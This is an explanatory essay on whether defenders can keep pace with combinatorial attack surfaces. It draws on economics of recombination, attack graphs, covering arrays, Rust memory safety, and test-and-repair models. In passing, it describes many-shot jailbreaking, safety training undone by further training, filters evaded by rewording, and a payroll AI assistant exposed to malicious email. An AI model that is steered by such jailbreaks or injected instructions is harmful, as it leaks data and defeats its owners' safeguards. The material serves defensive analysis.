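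The same goes for people who pool what they know. Two researchers whose knowledge doesn't overlap make exactly as many discoveries together as they would apart if θ is zero, but about 500 times as many if θ is 0.10 and each has 100 pieces of knowledge. It is hard to think of a real collaboration with a gain that large, so there is reason to doubt that θ could be as high as 0.10 with so many combinations available.

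Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls towards zero as knowledge grows, because knowledge eventually becomes too complex for any discovery tool. On that assumption, a better AI system speeds up discovery only temporarily. But if θ settled at any value above zero, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. They adopt the assumption partly to avoid that outcome, and they do not estimate θ from data, so we can't use their model to predict whether AI will produce a temporary burst of discoveries or a lasting acceleration. The model also doesn't include an opponent, and defenders could use the same tools to raise their own φ and θ.

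*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives some idea of how good AI has become at choosing what to test. It had AI models design experiments for eight problems in AI research, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding system and the same limit of 40 hours on one chip. The strongest of the 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached comparable results with 2.3 times less computing than the best human attempt on each problem, though the uncertainty is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times). The model cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts did.

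As a very rough illustration, suppose the thief with 5,000 tests and 49 working pairs among 153 million got the same benefit. The 5,000 tests would be as effective as 11,500 without it, raising the chance of success from about one in 600 to about one in 270. A lower price per test may matter more, since a thief who could afford 30 times as many tests at the old level of skill would have a chance of about one in 21.

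The gain in computing efficiency has been doubling about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the models' final results has been doubling only about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that give quick feedback and are easy to check. A thief often has neither advantage. A failed login, for example, doesn't explain what went wrong and may alert the firm.

### Near and distant combinations

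Two ingredients are close together if many cooks have combined them, like chicken and rice, and far apart if few have, like chicken and ice cream. If AI mostly helps people find more combinations like chicken and rice, defenders can at least guess where to look. They would have a harder time if it helped people find combinations that nobody had thought of.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models how research firms choose the distance between the ideas they combine. In the model, distant combinations succeed less often but are worth more when they do. AI raises the chance of success at every distance, and raises it proportionally more for distant combinations. In the paper's simulation formula, moving from no AI to full automation makes a combination at distance 1 about twice as likely to succeed, and one at distance 3 more than seven times as likely.

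The model assumes that advantage, so it can't be evidence that AI favours distant combinations. It does show that firms may return to nearby ones despite the advantage. A successful firm has a monopoly until a rival's innovation replaces it. A distant combination opens more opportunities for rivals, who also have AI, so the monopoly may not last long. In the main simulation, the distance that firms choose rises until AI does about 80% of research tasks, then falls. If distant discoveries are more valuable and open more opportunities, and new firms can enter more easily, the peak comes at about 25%. If distant combinations open no more opportunities than nearby ones, automation never shortens the distance.

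How far this brake applies to attackers probably depends on how they make money. A thief who has emptied a bank account keeps the money even if a rival later finds a better attack. An exploit seller is more like the firms in the model, because an exploit loses value once a rival uses the same flaw and the victim notices. If the assumption about AI is right, the remaining forces in the model favour greater distance for the thief as AI improves.

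The evidence on that assumption is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hao and others, which found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5%. That suggests more work on familiar topics. They also cite Hill and Stein, who found that after the AI system AlphaFold2 predicted the structures of proteins, research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on other proteins.

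Distance also matters because inventions that use unfamiliar components or combinations are less useful on average but vary more in usefulness, according to research by Lee Fleming that Bazzichi and colleagues describe. For somebody who needs only one success, the variation can outweigh the lower average. Suppose quality is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for familiar combinations, and a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2 for unfamiliar ones. If success requires a quality above 4, an unfamiliar combination is about 200 times as likely to succeed. An attacker who can easily discard failures would therefore do well to search unfamiliar combinations.

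### Old parts in new drugs

Most of this is theory, and economists have usually had to treat "combination" as a metaphor. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, studies small-molecule drugs, where it is close to literal. These drugs contain functional groups, clusters of atoms that largely determine how a drug behaves in the body. Paracetamol has two, attached to a ring of carbon atoms. Software can identify the groups in any such molecule, so Teng could check whether a new drug contained a new group or only old ones.

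The data cover 13,786 patented anti-allergic drugs from 310 firms, and the drugs contain 1,044 different functional groups. Teng counted a drug as novel if it contained a group that no earlier drug in the data had used, and as a recombination if all its groups were already known but the firm had never used them together. The rest were refinements, in which a firm reused a set of groups from one of its own earlier drugs.

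Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs were recombinations and 13% were novel. The share of recombinations rose from 68% to 82% over the period, while the share of novel drugs fell from 20% to 8%. The 79% includes drugs whose set of groups a competitor had already patented. When Teng counted only sets that were new to the whole market, the share fell to 65%, still about five times the share of novel drugs.

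But firms kept patenting roughly 650 new drugs a year. The average drug had about five functional groups, and there are about 10 trillion ways to choose five groups out of 1,044. Firms had plenty of untried combinations, so something else must have limited them, such as money, laboratory time or the difficulty of finding molecules that work.

The differences between firms are stronger evidence. A firm that had used 1% more functional groups in the past patented about 1.07% more new drugs over the next five years, or 0.88% more after adjusting for firm size. So a firm with twice as many functional groups produced about twice as many drugs, whereas the number of possible combinations would have risen exponentially. Agrawal and colleagues' formula predicts this when θ is close to zero. This is only a correlation, and firms with more functional groups may also have had better chemists, but it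 gives no sign of a combinatorial explosion in useful products.

Teng nevertheless concludes that recombination sustains economic growth. In a model fitted to these data, growth eventually stops if firms can't recombine, because new parts become too hard to find.

The study makes it plausible that most harmful inventions also use known parts, but it gives no estimate of how many combinations would work. Such an estimate would require data on failures as well as successes, and the database may miss candidates that failed early, before anybody disclosed them. Drug companies also have to find something that treats an allergy without poisoning the patient, while a person who wants to cause harm doesn't need to meet the second condition. Unlike attackers, the firms had nobody trying to stop them from succeeding.

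Even if the proportions carried over, a defender couldn't safely ignore new components. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, patents on novel drugs had about 2.8 times the stock-market value of patents on refinements, while patents on recombinations had 1.7 to 2 times that value. If attacks were similar, a defender who watched only for new uses of known components would catch most attacks but miss some of the most valuable ones.

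## Must defenders check every combination an attacker could use?

The main argument for yes is that a thief needs only one attack to work. The Cloud Security Alliance expresses it as a formula. Call each route to the attacker's goal a *path*, and each defence along it, such as a login check, a *layer*. If b is the chance that an attacker gets past a given layer, then:

P(breach) = 1 − ∏(over paths) [1 − ∏(over layers) b]

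The symbol ∏ means "multiply these together". The inner product is the chance of getting past every layer on one path. The outer product is the chance that all the paths fail, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one works.

The chance of a breach falls as defenders add layers to each path and rises with the number of paths. Suppose every path has three layers, and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each layer. Any one path then works with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. With 100 such paths, the chance of a breach is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With 1,000 paths, it is about 63%.

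The defender can't ignore paths that start somewhere unimportant, either. An administrator's old workstation may hold nothing of value but still connect to the company's main systems.

These numbers are all estimates, which the Cloud Security Alliance describes as plausible values based on practitioners' experience. It compares the model to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy from inputs that are mostly guesses. The 9.5% therefore illustrates how the quantities relate, but it doesn't measure how often real firms get robbed.

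Defenders can also keep up more easily than the example suggests, because adding a fourth layer that lets through 10% of attacks to every path offsets a tenfold increase in paths. If each attack needs three components, doubling the number of components creates about eight times as many possible paths, which one more layer would offset. But if every new component doubled the number of paths, the firm would need another layer for every three or so components, and staff would soon have to pass dozens of checks for routine tasks such as reading email.

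Counting paths can mislead because a few poorly defended ones usually account for most of the risk. The paper compares two ways of stealing data from a company's cloud account. One goes through a patched database, a divided network and encryption, which an attacker has chances of 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.0001 of bypassing. These multiply to one in ten billion (the paper has one in a billion, which seems to be a slip). The other goes through a developer's home computer, with chances of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.9, which multiply to about one in 2,200. Fixing the second path would remove nearly all of the company's risk, even if there were a thousand more paths like the first.

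The formula also assumes that paths are independent. Suppose instead that all 100 paths go through the same login check, which an attacker has a 10% chance of passing, and that each path then has two more layers of its own with the same 10% chance. The chance of a breach falls from 9.5% to about 6.3%. More importantly, the firm can now cut its risk tenfold by lowering the chance of passing the login check to 1%.

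Dependence between layers makes an attack more likely to succeed. If one stolen administrator password switches off all three layers on a path, they amount to a single layer, and the attacker's chance of success on that path is 10% rather than 0.1%.

### Removing components

A defender who removes a component removes every combination that needs it, including the ones nobody has thought of. At the payroll firm, removing any one of the 20 components eliminates half the possible sets.

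That overstates the benefit if real attacks use only a few components. A given component appears in k/N of the possible chains of k components chosen from N. Removing one component from the payroll firm therefore eliminates 171 of its 1,140 three-component chains, or 15%, along with 10% of the pairs and 30% of the six-component chains.

A firm that removes one component for every one it adds therefore keeps the number of possible combinations constant, however fast that number would otherwise have grown. It has to keep pace with new components, which is much easier than keeping pace with new combinations.

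In a large network, though, removing one component eliminates only a small share of the possible combinations. With 2,000 components, it eliminates almost two million triples, which is 0.15% of the total. Removing components quickly reduces the number of working attacks only if many of those attacks share the same few components.

A *cut set* is a group of components whose removal blocks every path to the goal. The payroll firm's three working attacks have a cut set of two, the saved database password and the forged email. The firm could delete the file that holds the password and set its mail system to reject outside messages that use the finance director's address. This would block all three attacks without the firm having to check the other million sets of components. A firm that couldn't delete the file would need a cut set of three, such as the website flaw, the leaked staff password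 and the forged email.

Given a list of attacks, defenders can find a cut set by removing the component that appears in the most attacks and repeating until no attacks are left. This may not give the smallest cut set, but defenders don't need the smallest. Finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every large case. Getting the list of attacks is harder for defenders than finding a usable cut set from it.

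A defender can sometimes remove attack paths without listing every combination, by limiting which machines can talk to each other. If 1,000 computers can all connect directly, there are 499,500 possible connections. If the defender divides them into 20 groups of 50, leaves connections within each group open, and allows one controlled link between each pair of groups, the number falls to 24,690, about 5% of the original.

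### Checking all the paths at once

*A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis*, by Ammann, Pamula and colleagues, defines an attack path as a chain of exploits in which each one creates the conditions for the next, and an *attack graph* as the set of all such paths. The term goes back to 1998, when Phillips and Swiler's *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* proposed using such graphs to find the paths that are most likely to succeed or take the attacker the least effort.

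In early attack graphs, each point represented the state of the whole network. *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters* (Li and Hale, 2025) gives an example with a web server, a file server and a database server. An attacker can break into the web server or the file server from the internet, then use either one to break into the database server. This network has seven possible states: the attacker holds nothing, only the web server, only the file server, both of these, or the database server plus the web server, the file server or both.

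Seven is manageable, but k things that an attacker may or may not hold can give up to 2ᵏ states. Li and Hale generated a graph of this kind for a network of 150 computers, only 30 of which had a vulnerability. The graph had 5,859,375 states and 56,640,625 steps between them, and took up 13.5 gigabytes. Such graphs also contain repetition, because the same exploits in a different order count as a different path.

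*Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) describes a way around this that Paul Ammann and colleagues found in 2002. They assumed that attackers never lose anything they have gained, which is called the *monotonicity* assumption. An attacker who has broken into the web server still has access to it after breaking into the file server, so the order of the two doesn't matter, and trying every available exploit can never make the attacker worse off.

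The analysis then needs only one growing list of facts, rather than a separate record for every state:

1. List everything that is true at the start, such as "the website has this flaw".
2. Go through the known exploits. Wherever all the conditions for one are on the list, add its results.
3. Repeat until a full round adds nothing new.
4. Check whether the attacker's goal is on the list.

At the payroll firm, the first round gives the thief control of the web server, a staff login and, through the forged email, this month's payroll file. The second round adds the saved database password, which the thief can read from the web server or with the staff login. The third adds the whole database. The fourth adds nothing, so the analysis stops.

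Every round but the last adds at least one fact. With 1,000 possible facts and 5,000 exploits, the analysis takes at most about five million checks, whereas a graph of states could have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ points, a number with 302 digits. The work grows polynomially (roughly, as facts times exploits) rather than exponentially.

A defender doesn't have to check every combination of the listed components to find out whether any combination reaches the payroll data, and this is probably the best single reason to answer no. The defender can also delete the saved password from the list and rerun the analysis to see whether the thief can still reach the data.

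Li and Hale note that large networks can still overwhelm a single computer, even when the analysis takes only polynomial time. Calculating how likely an attacker is to succeed is also much harder than finding out whether they can. *FASHION* (2019) names this as the main drawback of the compact graphs, and mentions an earlier method for minimising risk that still needs all 2ᵏ states. Once paths share parts, the Cloud Security Alliance's simple formula no longer gives the right probability, and there may be no quick substitute.

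### When attackers lose ground

The monotonicity assumption is reasonable in most cases but not always, according to *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015). It would fail, for example, if an exploit crashed the server that the thief was using to reach the next one, or if several wrong guesses locked an account. It would also fail if the clerk became suspicious of the forged email and warned colleagues, one of whom then changed the leaked password.

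In all these cases the analysis overestimates what the thief can do. It may report an attack that would fail partway through, and the firm may spend money blocking it, but the analysis won't miss a real attack for this reason. The modeller has to be careful, though, with exploits that only work when something is missing. If an exploit requires the alarm system to be off, "the alarm system is off" has to be among the facts that an attacker can bring about.

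Missing information is a worse problem, because a flaw that nobody has discovered isn't on the list. The defender can partly allow for this by pretending that each program in turn has an unknown flaw and running the analysis again. Any program whose imaginary flaw leads straight to the payroll data needs another barrier in front of it. If the firm runs 50 programs, this takes 50 runs. Testing every pair of programs takes 1,225, which is still feasible.

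### Many combinations in one test

To use an attack graph, the defender must know what each exploit does. Often nobody knows in advance how the parts of a program will interact, and the only way to find out is to run it. Testers can avoid trying every combination in this case too.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) describes a word processor with ten text effects, such as bold and italic, each of which can be on or off. This gives 1,024 possible settings. If every bug depends on at most three of the effects, it is enough to test each group of three in all eight of its on-off patterns. There are 120 such groups, which makes 960 patterns to cover.

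Each test sets all ten effects at once, so it covers one pattern for each of the 120 groups. A table of tests that covers every pattern at least once is a *covering array*. For the ten effects, a covering array needs only 13 tests.

The saving increases with the size of the system. A system with 34 on-off switches has about 17 billion possible settings, but according to *Introduction to Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, 2011), 33 tests cover all three-way patterns and 85 cover all four-way patterns.

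A short calculation with random tests explains most of why so few tests are enough. The 34 switches form 5,984 groups of three, each with eight possible settings, which makes 47,872 patterns. A random test has a 7/8 chance of missing any particular pattern, so 81 random tests miss an average of 47,872 × (7/8)⁸¹, or about 0.96, patterns. Since the average is below one, at least one set of 81 tests must miss nothing. Careful design brings the number of tests down to 33.

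Doubling the number of switches to 68 produces more than eight times as many patterns, but the same calculation gives 97 tests, only 16 more. In general, the number of tests is proportional to vᵗ × log n, where n is the number of parameters, v is the number of values each can take, and t is the number that interact. The number of tests therefore grows slowly as parameters are added, but quickly as t increases.

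Attack chains also depend on order, which ordinary covering arrays don't capture. Kuhn (2023) describes sequence covering arrays, in which every ordering of any t events appears in at least one sequence, with other events allowed in between. The payroll firm's 20 components have 6,840 ordered triples. Each ordering of all 20 components contains 1,140 of these triples, and by the same argument as before, 49 orderings are enough to cover them all.

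Covering arrays, however, are much better suited to testing how software behaves under many settings than to testing whether a person could invent an attack. A single run of a program exercises all its settings together, because the program combines them. Giving a red team ten components doesn't exercise all 120 triples, because someone still has to work out how a leaked password and a printer might be combined in an attack.

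Testers also need a way to tell when something has gone wrong. A crash is obvious, but when the clerk emails the payroll file to a thief, every system involved behaves normally.

### An attacker who chooses the inputs

The small number of tests is only useful if NIST is right that failures depend on few factors. Kuhn and colleagues give figures for several kinds of system, as percentages of failures that need at most the given number of conditions:

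| Source of failures | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security software | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

The pattern has a plausible cause. In 7,685 decision points from aircraft software, 74% depended on a single variable and 98% on three or fewer. If programs rarely consult many variables at once, failures that need many should be rare as well. (One decision point did depend on 19.)

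Because these failures were mostly accidents, the record may underrepresent failures that require many conditions. Suppose a failure requires six independent conditions, each of which holds one time in a hundred. Ordinary use would trigger it once in a trillion runs, so it would probably never get into the data. An attacker who can read the program's code, or has an AI system read it, can work out the six conditions and set them all deliberately.

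The closest thing to evidence from attacks is a set of 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker make a system unavailable) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Of these, 93% needed only one condition to trigger, 99% needed at most two, and none needed more than three. So attackers don't seem to need elaborate combinations to make a system unavailable. But these vulnerabilities are only one type of flaw, and an easy one to notice. The database also leaves out any flaws too complicated for anyone to find.

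Another way to avoid the bias is to run every possible test and see which faults a smaller set would have missed. NIST reports that in several studies, covering all combinations of four to six factors caught every fault that exhaustive testing did, though it doesn't guarantee this result. One of Kuhn's examples is a set of web-browser functions with 36,626 possible tests. Covering all pairs took 702 tests and revealed 27 failures. Covering all groups of four took 1,818 tests and revealed all 72 known failures, although the testers did not run 1,309 of those tests.

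Even "exhaustive" testing covers only the values testers choose. A number in a program can often take billions of values, so testers have to pick a handful to represent the rest. If a program fails only when a field contains 4,294,967,295, the failure has one condition, but a test of all six-way combinations will still miss it if nobody put that value on the list. Attackers look for these odd values. The number of conditions that trigger a flaw is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to find.

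Kuhn and colleagues suggest that once developers have fixed the simple failures, those that remain may depend on more variables. That might explain why single conditions account for only 17% of the failures in network security products already in use. An attacker facing well-tested software can exploit only the failures that testing didn't remove.

*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes measuring this leftover part as the share of combinations that no test has reached. The 33 tests for the 34 switches cover all the three-way patterns, but they can cover at most 52% of the six-way patterns and 3% of the ten-way ones. These gaps are probably a small risk for random failures, but an attacker who knows which tests the defender used can search the untested patterns first.

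Covering arrays are therefore an efficient way to test for accidental failures. *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* (Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) reports that they achieve nearly the same result with 20 to 700 times fewer tests. Against an attacker, they make attacks harder to find but can't rule them out.

### Removing a whole class of flaw

Defenders do better if they can make an entire type of flaw impossible, because then nobody has to find the individual cases. The clearest example is *memory safety*. In the older languages C and C++, a mistake can let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it, and attackers can often use this to take control of the program. Rust, a newer language, prevents most such mistakes by rejecting code that might contain them.

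Google has been writing more of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in Rust. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown, and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported in November 2025 that this share had dropped below 20% for the first time.

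Google did this without rewriting all the old code. Vander Stoep explains that the strategy focuses on preventing flaws in new code and produces results quickly.

Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Android's older C and C++ code has had about 1,000 per million. One case is not much to base a rate on, and people have had far longer to search the older code. But even if the true rate for Rust were five times as high, the older code would still have about a thousand times as many vulnerabilities per line.

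Android's developers found the one case before release, and another defence would have stopped attackers from using it anyway. Android's memory manager leaves forbidden areas around large blocks of memory, so the faulty program would have crashed instead of silently overwriting other memory. This class of flaw is very rare in Android's Rust code but still possible, because about 4% of that code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the language normally forbids.

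Vander Stoep also points out that attackers can chain memory flaws together to get around defences, including those designed against memory flaws. If an attack needs two such flaws and a defender removes 90% of them at random, only about 1% of the possible pairs remain.

Android is now safer from memory flaws, but it still has many vulnerabilities of other kinds. If the published counts and shares refer to the same records, it had about 70 of these in 2019 and perhaps as many as 158 in 2024. Developers may have introduced more of them, or researchers who used to look for memory flaws may now look for other kinds. Android's November 2026 update alone fixed over 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). That is about as many as the 2024 figures imply in total for that whole year, though the two counts may not follow the same rules.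 One of the flaws fixed in November was critical and let attackers run their own code on a phone without any action by the user.

### Parts that are hard to remove

All these methods work best for a company like Google that writes its own software and can change it. Most firms can't. The Cloud Security Alliance cites a business system whose maker has abandoned it, a factory controller running on a ten-year-old operating system, and a custom program whose author left in 2014. Nobody is going to rewrite these in Rust, and even a simple patch may break other programs that depend on them. A firm can put barriers around these systems, but they remain in the graph.

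The paper estimates, from its author's roughly twenty years of consulting, that well-run organisations which outsource, retire and isolate systems aggressively still have 40 to 50% of their original problem left. The paper makes clear that this is one person's impression. The figure is also a poor measure of the remaining risk, because a 10% reduction that removes the routes to the most important systems can lower risk more than a 50% reduction elsewhere.

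Barriers can also be less complete than they look. A firm may block all network traffic between staff computers and its database, but an employee's cloud account may still have permission to read the same data. The firm has to block every route to the data, and someone may later make an exception and forget about it. The attack-graph analysis would reveal these gaps only if its list of facts described the network as it is now, not as the firm designed it.

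A component that many defences need is a good target for attackers, just as one that many attacks need is a good target for defenders. If every layer of a firm's defences relies on one login system, an attacker who takes over that system gets past all of them. Modern programs also rely on hundreds of packages of code written by other people, so one compromised package can open paths into thousands of organisations. Each organisation can limit what the package can do on its systems, but it usually can't remove the package and may not know it is there.

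Logic flaws are probably the hardest to deal with, because nothing in the system is broken. The payroll clerk is supposed to email the payroll file when the finance director asks. A memory-safe language won't stop the thief from posing as the director, and tests built from a covering array won't flag the result as a failure. The firm could require the clerk to phone the director before sending anything, which would defeat every version of the trick that relies on email alone.

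The AI assistant that reads incoming email and can query the payroll database is a harder case. The firm could make it safe by removing either ability, but it bought the assistant to do both.

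## Can testing and repair keep up with a growing attack surface?

If the payroll firm keeps its AI assistant, it must continue to find and repair the attacks that the assistant allows. Majumdar and Chavan work out when that is enough. In their model, X is the set of attacks that the system admits, and D is the set that its defence stops. The model runs in rounds, and both sets can change from one round to the next. Attacks in D are *covered*, and those in X but not in D are open. In each round, testers find some of the open attacks and developers repair them.

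The model rests on three assumptions:

- **Persistent discovery:** in every round, testers have at least a chance ε of finding any given open attack, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
- **Effective repair:** once testers have found an attack, the defence stops it from the next round on.
- **Retention:** later changes to the system never reopen an attack.

### How long a complete search takes

Start with one open attack. It survives a round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, so it survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. If there are N attacks, the chance that at least one survives can't be more than the sum of their separate chances, which gives:

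P(some attack is still open after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ

The bound shrinks towards zero as t grows, so testers of a fixed, finite surface will eventually finish. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), the chance that anything remains open is at most δ once t reaches:

log(N/δ) / ε

The logarithm is natural. If there are 1,000 attacks and testers have a 1% chance of finding each one per round, the firm needs 1,152 rounds to be 99% sure that none is left. With a million attacks it needs 1,843, so a thousand times as many attacks take only 60% more rounds.

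The assumptions are hard to meet, though. The payroll firm's red team isn't allowed to deceive staff, so it can't find the forged email attack no matter how many rounds it runs. Majumdar and Chavan point out that adding more varied tests does not guarantee that every attack has some chance of discovery.

Testers may also lose interest. Suppose their chance of finding a particular attack is 1/2 in the second round, 1/3 in the third, 1/4 in the fourth and so on. They will still find it eventually, because those chances add up to infinity. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they have an even chance of never finding it.

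Imperfect repairs do less damage than lost ones. If only half of all repairs work, and failed ones do no harm, the firm can replace ε with ε/2, and the search takes twice as long. When repairs are lost, the list of open attacks can grow again. For example, further training can undo an AI model's earlier safety training. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing list of known attacks that every new version must block, along with harmless requests that it must allow. Without the harmless requests, a filter that blocked everything would pass the test.

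### When the chance of discovery shrinks

Majumdar and Chavan's bound can also be applied to combinations of components, though they do not do this themselves. In the worst case, each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n components is a separate attack, and log(N/δ) is n × log 2 + log(1/δ). The number of rounds therefore grows linearly with the number of components, even though the number of attacks doubles with each one. At an ε of 1%, each new component adds about 69 rounds, so going from 20 components to 40 raises the total from 1,847 rounds to 3,234.

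On this reading, the combinatorial explosion hardly matters, but only because ε stayed at 1%. If the team runs 1,000 tests per round, each trying one attack, its chance of reaching any particular attack out of N is about 1,000/N. The search then takes about 19,000 rounds with 20 components and 36 billion with 40. Better planning wouldn't solve this, because even a team that never repeated a test would need at least 1.1 billion rounds to cover the 2⁴⁰ sets.

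So whether testers can keep up depends less on N than on what happens to ε as N grows.

Covering arrays, which are used in software testing, show how ε can stay fixed. A random test has a 1/8 chance of including any particular setting of three on-off switches, no matter how many switches there are in total. But someone trying to break into a payroll firm usually tests one route at a time.

A limit on the number of components an attack needs would also help. If no attack needs more than three, 40 components give only 10,700 sets to test. A team running 1,000 tests per round needs 11 rounds to test every set if it avoids all repeats, or about 150 if it picks sets at random and wants to be 99% sure it has tested them all.

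AI could increase the number of tests per round, but in the worst case even a millionfold increase from 1,000 tests would offset only about 20 more components. A model that identifies promising combinations could help much more. It would raise ε for the attacks it recognises, but it might lower ε almost to zero for attacks it has learned to dismiss.

### One repair for many attacks

Each test can also cover more attacks if one repair stops a whole family of them. Majumdar and Chavan call such a family a *patch region* and give a formula for comparing this kind of repair with one that stops a single attack.

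Suppose there are 1,000 open attacks, and each test hits one of the 1,000 at random, including those already repaired. When k attacks are still open, the next useful test takes 1,000/k tries on average. The early repairs are quick, and it takes about 693 tests to find the first half. The last attack alone takes 1,000. Adding up all the waits gives:

1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,485 tests

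Now suppose the same attacks form ten families of 100, and finding any member lets developers stop the whole family. Using 10 instead of 1,000 in the same sum gives about 29 tests.

If each family consists of the attacks that share one component, the number of families grows only as fast as the number of components. If each test is equally likely to hit any family, hitting every family at least once takes about 72 tests when there are 20 families and about 171 when there are 40. A cut set gives defenders the same advantage, but testing doesn't require them to list the attacks beforehand.

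However, the families have to be easy to find. If one of the ten has a single member and the other nine share the remaining 999 attacks, finding all ten takes at least 1,000 tests on average, because it takes that many to hit the lone attack. The repair also has to work on the whole family. A filter that blocks one malicious prompt may let through the same request in other words, so developers who count it as a repair of the family would overestimate their coverage.

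### Every attack repaired, and some always open

Many attack surfaces change over time. Developers keep increasing the amount of text that AI models can take in, which lets attackers use prompts that were previously too long. In *many-shot jailbreaking*, for example, the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of a model behaving badly, which can lead the model to do the same.

Majumdar and Chavan prove that, with probability 1, testing and repair still fix every attack permanently at some point, even if there are infinitely many attacks. They assume that after attack x first becomes possible in round a, testers have a chance of at least εₓ of finding it in each later round. The probability that it remains open in round t is then at most (1 − εₓ)^(t − a). Testing and repair can also fix all the attacks in any fixed stage of growth, such as those among all prompts of up to 1,000 words.

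But a system may never be free of working attacks. Suppose one new attack becomes possible each round, and the developers repair it in the next. Although no attack lasts more than a round, an attacker who looks at the right time always finds one.

The number of open attacks can even grow without limit. Suppose the surface grows by 2% per round and testers find 8% of the open attacks in each round. In the long run, about 20% of all attacks that have ever appeared are open, because 2/(2 + 8) is 20%. That means about 200 open attacks when the total is 1,000, and 2,000 when it is 10,000. The firm is in more danger each year even though the theorem holds throughout. If the surface gained a constant number of attacks per round instead, the number open would level off.

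### Does a proof rule out complete protection?

Vassilev (2025), a researcher at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every attack on an AI system. Guardrails are the rules and filters that block requests a system's owner doesn't allow. Vassilev adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement in mathematics.

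The argument begins with the claim that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence. For a large number n, a program can search all possible proofs for one showing that some forbidden prompt can't be produced by any program of length n or less, and print that prompt if it finds such a proof. This search program is itself much shorter than n, because writing down n takes only about log n digits. If it printed a prompt, it would contradict the proof it had just found. The search therefore never succeeds, even though infinitely many forbidden prompts can't be produced by programs that short. So the guardrails' checker can't verify every truth about forbidden prompts.

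The proof as it stands doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. The fact that the checker can't prove is about the length of the programs that could produce a prompt, not whether the prompt is forbidden, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing that length. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt would miss no forbidden ones, though it would be useless in practice.

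*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) states a more careful version of this claim for guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run. It calls a guardrail *sound* if it blocks every dangerous program and *complete* if it blocks only dangerous ones. No guardrail can be both, because it would have to solve a problem that no program can solve. A finite blacklist can't even be sound, since there are infinitely many dangerous programs. Defenders can still block every dangerous program if they accept blocking some harmless ones too. The payroll firm, for example, could stop its assistant from querying the database once it has read an email from outside. Staff would then lose some harmless uses, such as checking a supplier's question against the records.

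Vassilev also extends the claim to real systems, which limit the length of prompts. This limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. But Vassilev notes that there are too many possible prompts to test them all with the resources on Earth.

This is consistent with Majumdar and Chavan, who let the defence change. Suppose the possible attacks form an endless list x₁, x₂, x₃, …, and the defence in round t stops the first t of them. Every version of the defence is incomplete, as Vassilev says, but the defence stops attack xₙ from round n onwards. Vassilev's practical advice is much the same as Majumdar and Chavan's, which is to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating the guardrails.

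### Making the search unprofitable

A defender who can't close every gap may still be able to make searching for one a bad investment. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits to a plan and the other sees it and responds. The defender first pays for testing and repair, and the attacker then decides how much effort to spend looking for a flaw. Five quantities matter:

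- m is the rate at which the defender finds and removes a flaw before anyone uses it.
- μ is the rate at which the defender ends a break-in once it has happened.
- v is what the attacker gains per day of access.
- r is the attacker's rate of discovery per unit of effort.
- c_A is the attacker's cost per unit of effort.

If the attacker spends a small amount of effort a, the chance of finding the flaw before the defender does is about ra/m. A successful attacker keeps access for 1/μ days on average, which is worth v/μ. The effort therefore earns about vra/(mμ) and costs c_A × a. Further effort earns less and less, so if the first bit isn't worth it, none is. The attacker gives up when:

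m × μ ≥ vr / c_A

Suppose access to the payroll firm is worth $10,000 a day to a thief. A unit of effort costs $1,000 and finds flaws at a rate of 0.01 per day, so vr/c_A is 0.1. The firm takes 20 days on average to find a flaw (m = 0.05) and one day to end a break-in (μ = 1). The product mμ is 0.05, below the 0.1 needed to deter the thief, and a thief who chooses the best level of effort gets in 29% of the time. The firm can deter the thief by halving either the time it takes to find a flaw or the time it takes to end a break-in.

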